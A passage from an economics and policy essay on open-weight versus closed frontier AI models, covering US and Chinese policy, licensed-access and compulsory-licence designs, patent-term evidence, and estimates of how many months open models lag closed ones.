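The US government did not ban Chinese open-weight models. In August the White House settled on a testing framework that explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

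### Three grounds for openness

The letter combines three reasons to want open weights: they may lower prices and improve products, spread power over AI among more people and organisations, and strengthen the country whose companies release them. All three can support the same policy when the best open models are domestic, but in 2026 the best ones were Chinese.

Someone who cares only about consumers has little reason to object when American companies use Chinese open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took this view when he told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* contrasts his remark with the alarm of national security officials. The House committees found that American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, customisable and close to the frontier, and that no American open model competes at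 the same price and performance. A ban would leave those companies paying more or using worse models. Brookings compares a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States, which it blames for higher prices and less choice. But price alone is not a reason to insist on open weights, because a sufficiently cheap hosted model would serve the same customers equally well.

The committees take the same facts as a warning that open release is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They compare it to the spread of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, describes how adoption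 leads to improvements and then to more adoption. By March 2026 developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The delivery company DoorDash, one of the three companies the committees examined, also signed the letter. Its business benefits from a cheap model that the committees want an American product to replace.

People concerned with the distribution of power worry about control by any single government. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that they would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through an online service. Within a week, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke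 argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

Beijing could not take back the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have, but it could block the release of a successor. Frontier models fall behind within months, so a company that relies on Chinese weights can keep the model it has but cannot count on getting the next one. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's call in July to encourage open source came with a call for "security and controllability", and thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

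American open models would reduce this dependence, but they would also be available to Chinese companies and the Chinese army. So a government that wants its country to stay ahead has a reason to keep the best models closed and release weaker ones. Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose a similar arrangement, in which American laboratories would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. In return, the laboratories would receive antitrust protection so that they could cooperate on security and on countering distillation. Consumers would gain a steady supply of cheap models, but anyone who wanted open weights in order to limit the power of a few firms would have to accept that those firms could legally work together.

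## The case for licensed access

A developer that stores a model's weights on guarded servers keeps most of its control over the model, whatever it charges for access. Supporters of licensed access would therefore leave the weights with the developer, or with a few companies that a government can find, and settle separately, by contract or law, who may use the model and what they pay.

If licensed access works, the developer still earns enough to train a successor, and nobody can download a dangerous model that could not then be recalled. But the developer can no longer cut off a business that depends on its model, or charge what it likes for as long as it keeps its technology secret. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, add that it is fair for the public to share in the gains from AI, because AI builds on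 research that the public paid for.

Licensed access concerns other people's permission to use or host a developer's model, but "licensing" has another meaning in the American debate. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* applies the word to the government's nominally voluntary framework for frontier models, which concerns a developer's permission to release its own model.

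| Design | Who sets the terms | Who pays | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary hosting | The developer and the host | The host's customers | The developer and its chosen hosts |
| Duty to serve | The developer, under a rule against discrimination | Customers | The developer |
| Compulsory licence | A regulator or court | Hosts, through a royalty | The developer and licensed hosts |
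| Fixed term, then release | A legislature | Customers during the term | The developer, then anyone |
| Public buyout | An auction, plus a markup the government sets | Taxpayers | Usually anyone |
| Prize | The sponsor | The sponsor | Anyone, if the rules require release |

### Private deals and a duty to serve

Closed developers already make hosting deals with cloud companies, but they choose the hosts, and some hosts own part of the developer. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) note in *AI Neutrality* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested billions in Anthropic. Developers don't have to admit a host that would undercut their prices.

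Companies have also begun to pool patents. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the drug company Genentech founded the Shared AI License Foundation, according to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first ever patent licensing group*. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) explains that members license each other's patents on models and the software around them. This protects members from some lawsuits but doesn't give anyone access to model weights.

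Ramzanali and Rajan want the law to limit an AI developer's freedom to choose its customers. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool relied on Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. When a reporter asked why, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase. Anthropic also sells its own programming tool, Claude Code.

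Their draft statute would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, access or reliability. The rule would cover the developer's own products and the companies it has invested in. A developer could still sell faster service for more money, but it would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing customers. It could not charge customers for switching to a rival or use their confidential business information to compete with them. Exceptions would let it turn away foreign adversaries, fraudsters and people who threaten security. The draft leaves Congress to choose the enforcing agency.

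The rule has precedents in the duties that English courts placed on innkeepers and American law placed on railways and telephone companies. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bans similar discrimination by large platforms. However, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that the European Commission decided not to extend the Act to generative AI.

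A duty to serve does not limit the general level of prices. A developer that charged everyone $5 would comply, and a user who values the service at $3 would still go without. Regulators would also have to judge whether a developer's reasons for refusing service were valid. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships", which may be a valid reason, since computing capacity can run short.

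Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, doubt that the industry needs this general kind of intervention. They argue that cheaper followers match the best model about six months later, and that customers have several differentiated products to choose from. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a temporary lead can still do lasting damage, because small advantages compound in a fast-moving market. A start-up can lose most of its customers in less than six months, and some of Windsurf's users left for a competitor within days.

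### Compulsory licences and the price of access

A compulsory licence goes further, because a regulator sets the royalty instead of the developer. A company that wanted to host a model would apply to the regulator, which would check the company's security. The host would then sell access to the model and pay the developer the royalty.

Few people proposed compulsory licensing for frontier models in 2025 or 2026. The best-known proposals cover training material. A working paper from an Indian government department would let developers train on any lawfully accessed work in return for a fixed percentage of their AI revenue, and authors could not opt out, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* (2025). The law professor Kristelia García suggests compulsory licences for publishers' content so that small AI companies can afford it. For the models themselves,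 the closest proposals are the neutrality rule and calls to regulate AI as a public utility, with reasonable rates and guaranteed access.

A royalty can be set as a percentage, as in India's case, or by working out what the developer needs to recover its training cost. The hypothetical model from earlier shows the difference. It cost $1 billion to train and has two groups of buyers, one valuing 300 million units at $8 each and the other valuing 100 million at $3. If several licensed hosts compete, the price falls to the running cost plus the royalty. When the royalty is a share *s* of revenue, the host keeps (1 − *s*) of each dollar, so the price must be 1/(1 − *s*) dollars to cover the $1 running cost per unit.

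| Royalty | Price | Units sold | Developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of revenue | $1.25 | 400 million | $100 million |
| Two-thirds of revenue | $3.00 | 400 million | $800 million |
| $2.50 per unit | $3.50 | 300 million | $750 million |
| $3.33 per unit | $4.33 | 300 million | $1 billion |

A 20% royalty makes the model cheap for everyone but leaves the developer $900 million short of its training cost. A two-thirds royalty, the highest at which the second group still buys, doesn't cover that cost either. A regulator trying to recover the full $1 billion might divide it by 400 million units and set a royalty of $2.50 per unit. That raises the price to $3.50, at which the second group stops buying and royalty income is only $750 million. Recovering the full cost from the first group alone takes a royalty of $3.33 per unit. The first group then pays 67 cents less than the $5 price,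 and the second group goes without the model.

Two royalty rates would do better than one. If hosts paid $2.67 on units sold to the first group and $2 on units sold to the second, the developer would receive its $1 billion and hosts would serve everyone, charging the two groups $3.67 and $3. This works only if hosts can tell the groups apart, perhaps by country or type of customer, and buyers in the second group do not resell.

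A percentage royalty is easier to administer, because nobody has to audit the training budget. But it ties the developer's income to the price of computing, so if the running cost halved, a two-thirds share would yield half as much per unit. A host could also avoid paying by giving the model away and charging more for storage. A royalty based on cost avoids both problems, but it gives developers a reason to inflate their costs, and it has to cover failed training runs too. If one run in five fails, the successful ones must each bring in $1.25 billion. The royalty in the example then rises to $4.17 and the price to $5.17, which is more than the unregulated developer charged.

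Goldstein and Salib think price regulation would be especially harmful in AI. They argue that utility regulation suits a settled technology, whereas even leading researchers disagree about how AI will improve, and the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets. They would accept some monopoly profit as the reward for those bets. Their objection is weaker against a royalty on an existing model than against a regulator who approves future products, but investors who expect low royalties on the next model will invest less in it.

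### Licensing a secret

The most serious difficulty is that a closed model's weights are secret. When a government orders a compulsory licence on a drug patent, the patent has already disclosed the compound, and a competent manufacturer mainly needs permission. Permission to run a closed model is useless without the weights, so the government would have to make the developer hand them over. Every host that received them would be another place from which someone could steal them, and a leak would in effect be an open release.

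One reply is that the regulator can leave the weights with the developer and order it to run the model and sell capacity wholesale at a set price, which other companies can then resell. The developer still controls quality and capacity, so the regulator has to check that it doesn't serve its resellers badly.

Another reply is to give the weights to a few hosts that meet strict security standards. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run other companies' closed models, so this is practical. But keeping the number of hosts small for security reduces competition, which limits how far prices can fall.

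Both replies work for access to an existing model, but neither gives anyone the knowledge to build the next one, which a patent is at least meant to do. A host with a licence for this year's weights would have to apply again next year, because the training methods would still be secret. That may be an advantage for safety, but it is a loss for anyone who hoped that licensing would create new developers.

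### Exclusivity that expires

In their analysis of inequality, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that secrecy or a patent brings a successful innovator rents, meaning income beyond the cost of innovating, when only a few people or companies can innovate. If many equally skilled competitors can try, expected rents fall to zero, although a few winners may still become enormously rich.

It is unclear whether frontier AI companies earn rents. Few companies can afford to compete, which suggests they do. But Anthropic still made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, and Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year in revenue and keep about 1% as profit. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument for redistributing rents applies only to the extent that rents exist.

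They offer a shorter patent term as one way to redistribute them when the government cannot simply tax the winners and pay the losers. During the term the innovator collects the savings from cheaper production. After it, competition passes them on to buyers. They approximate the present value of workers' income as

(1 − *i*) × [1 − (1 − *τ*)*b*] / (*r* − *g*)

where *i* is the share of output that goes to investment, *b* the share of the rest that innovators take, *τ* the tax on innovators, *r* the discount rate and *g* the growth rate. A longer term raises *g*, which helps workers, and raises *b*, which hurts them.

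Suppose, for illustration, that *i* is 20%, *τ* is zero and *r* is 5%. If a short term gives innovators 10% and produces 1% growth, workers' income is worth 18 times current annual output. A longer term that gives innovators 20% and produces 2% growth raises this to about 21 times. A very long term that gives them 35% but produces only 2.2% growth lowers it to about 19 times. Korinek and Stiglitz find that, under fairly general conditions, the best combination of term and tax still leaves some growth, so workers would not want to abolish innovators' rewards.

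They add that an innovator may stay dominant after a patent ends if its product becomes more useful as more people use it. They think low-skilled workers may gain more from spending programmes funded by a tax on rents than from lower prices, which mostly help people with money to spend. They also suggest giving workers shares in companies. OpenAI's leaders have discussed a similar idea, a government stake in AI laboratories that could reach households through investment accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). That would share the profits but leave access unchanged, and a government that owned part of a developer would gain when its prices rose.

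Korinek and Stiglitz's policy works through the patent term, which closed weights don't have. To get the same effect, a law would have to set a date on which the developer must publish the weights. In the running example, a one-year limit would let the developer collect its $1.2 billion first. The price would then fall to $1, and users would gain about $117 million a month. The limit would matter only for a developer whose lead lasted longer than a year, because a free rival that caught up sooner would already have brought the price down.

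Releasing a model on a fixed date is also dangerous if the model is no safer by then. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, from a monitored service to full release, and only when the evidence supports it. *Position* (2025), a paper on small "analog" models, proposes that frontier laboratories publish a much smaller version of each model after a set delay. Researchers could study it for faults that the larger model might share, while the larger model's valuable weights stayed private.

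Forced openness can also lead a developer to charge more from the start. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-period model in which a developer may start with a low fee because customers who learn to work with its AI model tend to stay. If the law makes the developer disclose everything that helps customers adapt its AI model, and this also makes a rival's easier to adopt, the developer can no longer keep those customers. It then charges a higher fee from the start, and the harm from that fee can outweigh the benefit of openness. The effect can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to the rival.

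### Buying a model or offering a prize

A government could instead pay the developer and let everyone use the model. In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), Kremer proposed a way to do this for patents, starting from a French precedent. In 1839 France bought the patent on the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, and put it in the public domain.

A government buying out a patent has to decide how much to pay, and Kremer (1997), in *Patent Buy-Outs*, proposed using an auction. Companies bid for the patent, which reveals what it is worth to a private owner. The government then offers the inventor that value times a markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners. Kremer suggested a markup of "perhaps two". If the inventor accepts, the patent usually enters the public domain. Occasionally the highest bidder gets it instead, so bidders have a reason to bid what they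 think it is worth.

Suppose bidders expect to sell the hypothetical model at $5 and so bid $1.2 billion. The government pays twice that, $2.4 billion. Once hosts sell the model at $1, its total value to users above running costs is $2.3 billion, so a markup of two roughly matches that value. But users are only $1.4 billion better off than they were at $5, which is $1 billion less than taxpayers spent. The purchase makes sense if the larger reward leads someone to train valuable models that nobody would otherwise have trained.

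Kremer thought the scheme might suit drugs particularly well, but warned that bidders might collude. It would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Few companies could make full use of a frontier model, so the auction would have few bidders, and one friendly to the seller could inflate the price. A model's value also falls within months, so the auction would have to be quick. The scheme usually ends in open release, so the government should buy only models it would be willing to let anyone have.

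A prize sponsor announces the reward before anyone does the work. *The Anti-Constitutional IP Clause* (2025) presents prizes as the most promising replacement for exclusive rights in AI. It argues that America's founders chose exclusive rights largely because they lacked the money for alternatives, but acknowledges that its proposals need much more empirical testing.

Prizes leave the risk with the competitors. If four equally good laboratories each had to spend $1 billion for a one-in-four chance of winning, none would enter for a prize of less than $4 billion, unless the losers could sell what they had built. The sponsor also has to describe the goal in advance, which is hard when experts disagree about how AI will develop. A prize fits a narrower task better, such as building a small model that accurately translates a neglected language. The sponsor can test the entries and require open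 weights without much risk, and training is cheap enough for several teams to try.

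## Whether longer exclusivity buys more research

Capping a developer's royalties, giving closed weights an expiry date or allowing copies early would reduce what the developer earns from a model. The harm from such policies depends on how much less research companies would do in response. Economists have studied that response mainly through patents, because they can observe what companies do when governments change patent law.

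### The best length for a patent

Nordhaus gave the standard account, most fully in his 1969 book *Invention, Growth, and Welfare*. A longer term of exclusivity leads companies to attempt inventions they would otherwise have skipped. It also keeps prices high for longer on inventions they would have made anyway. At the best length, adding another year would do as much harm through high prices as good through new inventions.

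Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate the model as a company's choice among possible projects. The company goes ahead with a project if

*p* × *t* × *π* ≥ *c*

where *p* is the chance that the research succeeds, *t* the number of years the company can sell the invention without competition, *π* the yearly profit during that time and *c* the cost of the research. To keep the arithmetic simple, they assume that profits grow at the discount rate, so that a distant year counts as much as the present one.

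Suppose a project costs $500 million, has an even chance of success and would earn $60 million a year if it succeeds. The company expects $30 million for each year of exclusivity, so it needs nearly 17 years to break even. It will go ahead under a 20-year patent but not under a 15-year one.

Now suppose that companies already produce 100 inventions under 20-year patents. A 21st year of high prices costs users $3 million per invention, or $300 million in all. Each additional invention is worth $50 million to society after its research costs. The extension is worthwhile only if it brings about more than six new inventions, an increase of more than 6%.

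Budish and colleagues argue that a key number for patent policy is the percentage by which research rises when patents last a year longer. It is hard to measure because a researcher has to work out which feasible inventions companies never attempted.

Companies also discount future profits. At a discount rate *r*, a profit of *π* a year forever is worth *π*/*r* today, and the first *T* years of it are worth (*π*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*rT*)). A term of *T* years therefore captures a share 1 − e^(−*rT*) of the total value.

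| Term | 5% discount rate | 10% discount rate | 10% discount rate, profits shrinking 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22.1% | 39.3% | 77.7% |
| 10 years | 39.3% | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| 20 years | 63.2% | 86.5% | 99.8% |
| 25 years | 71.3% | 91.8% | 99.9% |

At a 10% discount rate, a 20-year patent covers about 86% of the present value of a constant, perpetual stream of profits, and five more years add only about 5 points. At 5%, 20 years cover 63% and five more add 8 points. So a company that discounts heavily gains little from a longer patent, while users still pay high prices in the extra years.

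The last column adds Nordhaus's estimate of how fast innovators' profit margins shrink, and there the years after the tenth are worth almost nothing. *Patent Protection* examined West German patents from 1953 to 1988 in computers, textiles, combustion engines and pharmaceuticals. Holders had to pay to keep each patent in force, so their payments indicate what they thought it was worth. Estimates based on those payments imply that many of the inventions quickly became obsolete.

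A longer patent does not always hurt users. According to *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term*, Nordhaus's trade-off depends on assuming that all investment happens at a fixed time. If a company can choose when to invest, a longer patent may lead it to invent sooner. For example, an invention made in 2040 under a five-year patent becomes free to copy in 2045. If a ten-year patent leads someone to make it in 2033 instead, users get it seven years sooner and it becomes free to copy in 2043. Lengthening the patent has this benefit only up to some minimum term, beyond which the trade-off returns. The argument fits inventions that companies would otherwise postpone, but it fits frontier AI less well because several laboratories are already racing to be first.

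### What happened when governments strengthened patents

Lerner (2002), in *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years*, identified 177 substantial changes to patent policy in the 60 largest economies between 1852 and 1998. Half altered the length of patents, and nearly two thirds clearly strengthened protection. Lerner counted the patent applications that each country's residents filed at home and in Britain, where patent policy stayed fairly constant, from two years before each change to two years after. He then subtracted the growth expected from worldwide trends.

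After a country strengthened patent protection, its residents' adjusted applications fell, both at home and in Britain. Foreigners applied for more patents in that country, so the changes mattered to patent holders, but they don't seem to have led residents to invent more. Strengthening worked better in richer countries. It brought 636 more British applications than a weakening or ambiguous change did in a country with three quarters of the richest nation's income per head, but no more in a country with one quarter of the richest nation's income.

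Japan's 1988 patent reform allows a closer look at companies. Until then, a Japanese patent could contain only one independent claim, the statement that defines what a patent covers, so competitors could often patent something very similar. The reform let companies put many claims in one patent. Much of the pressure for it came from the United States, so it is unlikely that Japanese companies' research plans caused the change.

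Sakakibara and Branstetter (2001), in *Do stronger patents induce more innovation?*, tracked research spending at 307 listed Japanese manufacturers before and after Japan's 1988 patent reform. Spending had been rising since the early 1980s and dipped below that trend in 1988 and 1989. Companies that held many patents raised their spending less than others. The reform also extended protection by up to five years for drugs delayed by safety reviews, but research spending at 26 drug companies did not rise significantly.

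The companies did notice the law, since they began writing more claims into each patent. Managers told Sakakibara and Branstetter that outside agents prepared most of their patent documents and that patent departments often had little contact with researchers. This explanation would not apply to a frontier AI laboratory, where the same few executives decide how much to spend on the next model and how to protect it.

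These results don't prove that exclusivity has no effect. Lerner measured patent applications instead of research, and two years is a short time for a new laboratory to produce anything. Japan's reform mostly made patents broader, not longer. Budish and colleagues add that companies invent for a world market, so a change in one small country barely alters what an invention will earn and should produce little response for researchers to find.

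By contrast, a 2009 study by David Abrams, which Budish and colleagues review, suggests that longer patent terms increase patenting. When an international trade agreement lengthened American patent terms by an average of 114 days, patent applications rose by 21%, which would imply a 66% rise for a full extra year. But many applicants had timed their applications around the date of the change, and Abrams acknowledged that this might explain most or all of the increase.

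### Evidence from cancer trials

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, used differences in the length of cancer drug trials rather than changes in the law. A drug company usually files its patent before testing the drug on patients, so every year of testing uses up a year of the patent. The company generally has to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly in patients who are expected to die soon, but may take many years in patients with an early cancer.

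They give two prostate cancer trials as an example. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread and took three years, while the other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread and took 18. If each company had patented its treatment on the first day of the trial, it would have had 17 years of exclusive sales for the faster treatment and two for the slower one. At a 10% discount rate, those periods account for 82% and 18% of the value of an endless profit stream starting when each treatment went on sale. A private company paid for the three-year trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year one.

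The same pattern appears in trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials studied cancers that had spread, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, while just over 6,000 studied cancers that had not spread, which had a rate of about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer trials.

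Early cancers might be harder to study, or patients might pay less for the drugs. To test these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. Regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so trials can finish quickly even if patients live for years. For these cancers, higher survival did not go with fewer trials. Allowing for differences in survival, leukaemias and lymphomas had on average about twice as many trials as other cancers, but the numbers were similar among cancers that kill quickly, where a blood count saves little time. So the length of trials, rather than a lack of scientific ideas, probably explains much of the gap.

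Governments also prefer research that produces results soon, so the researchers compared public and private trials. When survival was 10 points higher, there were about 9% fewer public trials, and private trials fell by a further 4%. Nearly all the trials that lasted longer than 20 years, the length of a patent, had public funding. About half of all trials did not report who paid for them, which makes the comparison less certain. Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because longer testing led companies to leave some treatments undeveloped.

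This is the best evidence in this group that companies respond to how long they expect to earn. It does not show how much of the response comes from patents, since managers who care too much about quick profits would also avoid slow trials. In 2016, Budish and colleagues calculated that an extra year of patent life would raise research by 7% to 24% if patents were the only reason that shorter trials attract investment. They call that assumption very strong and conclude that economists have "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on the response. In the invented example above, even a 7% increase would justify a longer patent, but the results from Japan would not.

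### What companies rely on

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports answers from 1,478 American manufacturing research laboratories to the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey. The laboratories gave the share of their recent innovations for which each method had protected the company's advantage. For new products, secrecy and lead time each scored just over 50%, while patents came last among the main methods. Secrecy came first in 17 industries and lead time in 13.

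Patents scored above 50% in only two industries, drugs and medical equipment. Laboratories that chose not to patent an invention often said that competitors could legally design around the patent, or that the application would disclose too much. In a similar survey from 1983, secrecy ranked last among the main methods of protecting products, so it seems to have become much more important over the next eleven years.

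Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, report that about 95% of companies in American census surveys from 2008 to 2015 said ordinary patents were not important to them. Trade secrets ranked well ahead. But the companies that hold patents, fewer than 2% of the total, account for over 90% of private research spending. Neither figure shows what companies would do without patents, because large companies both spend more on research and use every form of protection more.

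### Why drugs depend on patents, and whether AI is similar

A drug company spends heavily to find out whether a compound is safe and works. Everyone can then see from the patent and the trials which compound to make, and a generic manufacturer can copy it for a small fraction of the cost. Generic companies usually prepare to enter the market as soon as a patent ends. Many drugs still sell well near the end of their patents, so the last years of protection are valuable.

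Frontier AI resembles drugs in its large initial cost. A failed training run also earns nothing, like a failed drug trial.

Copying a closed model is harder than copying a drug. A customer who buys a pill can analyse it, but a customer of Claude receives only answers. In this respect a closed model is more like a manufacturing process that a company uses on its own premises. Cohen and colleagues found that secrecy was clearly the most effective protection for new processes, because outsiders rarely see them. Distillation weakens the comparison, since a rival can gain some of the model's ability by training on its answers, but the rival still has to pay for its own training and computing.

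Open weights are easier to copy than a drug, because a generic manufacturer needs a factory and a regulator's approval, while someone who downloads a model needs only computing power to run it. A developer that releases its weights under a permissive licence is therefore in roughly the position of a drug company without a patent.

A model also loses its value much faster than a drug. Suppose its profits halve every six months and the developer discounts at 10% a year. Three months of exclusivity would capture 31% of the profit the model could ever earn, six months 52%, a year 77% and two years 95%. A 20-year patent would therefore add only 5 points to what a two-year lead captures, while extending exclusivity from three months to six would add 21. So for frontier AI, the important question is how many months pass before rivals catch up, and studies of patents that last 15 or 20 years provide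 little evidence on that.

On these points, a closed frontier model is more like a semiconductor than a drug. Semiconductor companies in the Carnegie Mellon survey emphasised secrecy and lead time. But chipmakers need factories and specialised equipment to imitate one another, while stolen or published weights work as soon as someone runs them. A closed developer loses nearly all its protection if its weights leak, whereas a drug company still has its patent when the formula is public.

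The cancer trials also suggest that AI developers have a reason to test less, or to prefer safety work that produces results quickly. Time spent testing a finished model uses up part of a developer's lead, just as time in trials uses up part of a patent's term. If rivals will catch up in six months and safety tests take three, the developer can sell without equal competition for only three months.

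Policy could reduce that pressure or make it worse. If a law required developers to publish their weights a fixed time after training ended, more testing would leave them less time to sell access before the weights became public. Starting the term on the day of release would avoid this. Budish and colleagues proposed the same remedy for drugs, with exclusivity that runs from regulatory approval. But such a rule cannot stop a rival from catching up during the tests.

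### When each invention builds on the last

The optimal-term model ignores how inventions build on one another, which is a serious omission for AI. Developers make each AI model with methods they learned from earlier ones, and other companies build products on top of it, so exclusive rights can encourage one step while slowing the next.

Suppose one company owns a model and another wants to develop a medical tool that needs it. The tool would cost $200 million to develop and earn $300 million. If the owner waits until the tool is finished and then demands half the income, the developer loses $50 million. A developer that expects this will never start, even though the tool would earn $100 million more than it cost. Both companies would gain by agreeing beforehand on a fee below $100 million. But the developer may have to reveal its idea to get an agreement, and the owner could then build the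 tool itself.

Lerner describes a stronger version of this argument from a 2000 paper by James Bessen and Eric Maskin. They assume that only a company already selling in a market can make the next improvement. A strong patent on the first product then excludes everyone else who might have improved it, and society may get less innovation than with no patents. Lerner also cites a 1992 model by Nancy Gallini, in which a longer patent gives rivals more reason to spend money designing around it. Past a certain length, the inventor loses more from this imitation than it gains from the extra years.

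Companies use patents to obstruct one another. Cohen and colleagues found that firms in industries such as chemicals often patent related inventions to stop rivals from developing substitutes. Firms in telecommunications equipment and semiconductors, whose products combine many inventions, more often use patents to force rivals to negotiate. Boldrin and Levine argue that Watt's steam engine patent held back a later invention, the high-pressure engine.

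Secrecy slows later research in a different way. Rivals don't need permission to take the next step, but they must pay to rediscover what the developer already knows, and outsiders can't study or modify the model itself. Open weights remove some of these obstacles. Most of the variants that developers have built from Alibaba's Qwen models would have been impossible with a closed model. Still, many small adaptations don't amount to a new frontier model, which someone has to pay to develop.

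The balance therefore depends on who is likely to make the next improvement. Protecting the income of the few companies that can afford the largest training runs matters more if only they can make it, while access to the weights matters more if thousands of users could make it by adapting an existing model.

### Investments of tens of billions

The manufacturers in the Carnegie Mellon survey spent an average of 3.35% of sales on research. Their average sales were $4.5 billion, which suggests a research budget of roughly $150 million a year. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion, more than half its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. Applying the survey results to a frontier laboratory assumes that companies behave the same way when they spend a hundred times as much.

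Averages taken over many ordinary companies may not predict how an AI laboratory's spending responds to expected income. A manufacturer with 50 projects that expects 10% less income can drop the five least promising. A laboratory that plans one very large training run has to make it smaller, postpone it or cancel it. The laboratory also depends on outside investors, who have to believe in future profits. Its spending might barely change over a wide range of expected income and then collapse when investors withdraw, and the averages would not show where that point lies.

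More spending also does not necessarily produce more useful research. Budish and colleagues' economic models omit research races and the profit that one company takes from another. If four laboratories each spend $5 billion on AI models of similar ability, and longer exclusivity attracts a fifth that spends the same, research spending rises by 25% but users gain only a little extra choice.

The studies of legal changes mostly measured what happened when protection became stronger. About a quarter of the changes in Lerner's study clearly weakened protection, but Lerner counted patent applications, which don't show how much a company cuts research when it loses exclusivity. The history of compulsory licensing comes closer to showing this. The evidence from patent law changes is consistent with frontier spending hardly changing when a developer's lead falls from two years to one, and equally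 consistent with it stopping when the lead falls from six months to nothing.

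## How long a closed model keeps its lead

A closed model keeps its exclusivity only until an open-weight model matches its capability. Researchers can estimate the length of this lead only afterwards, from test scores, and their estimates for recent models range from about three to ten months.

### Measuring the lead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it measured how long open models took to reach each score on the index after closed models had reached it. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

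Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 with a different method. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lead was four months. Because the scores are noisy, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This rule favors the open model when scores are close. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lead grew to six months.

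Under the stricter rule, closed models led by at least five months when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released on 18 November 2025.

Another method measures the lead on each benchmark separately. It sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing each one and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, which gives a lead of 4.3 months. Applied to 17 benchmarks in 2026, the method puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. The results also suggest that the lead has been growing since R1.

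The British government's AI Security Institute explains its July 2026 estimates of the lead in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z AI released in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the testers think would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lead in cyber capability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

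| Estimate | Period | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Threshold matching, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Threshold matching, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
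| Epoch AI, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

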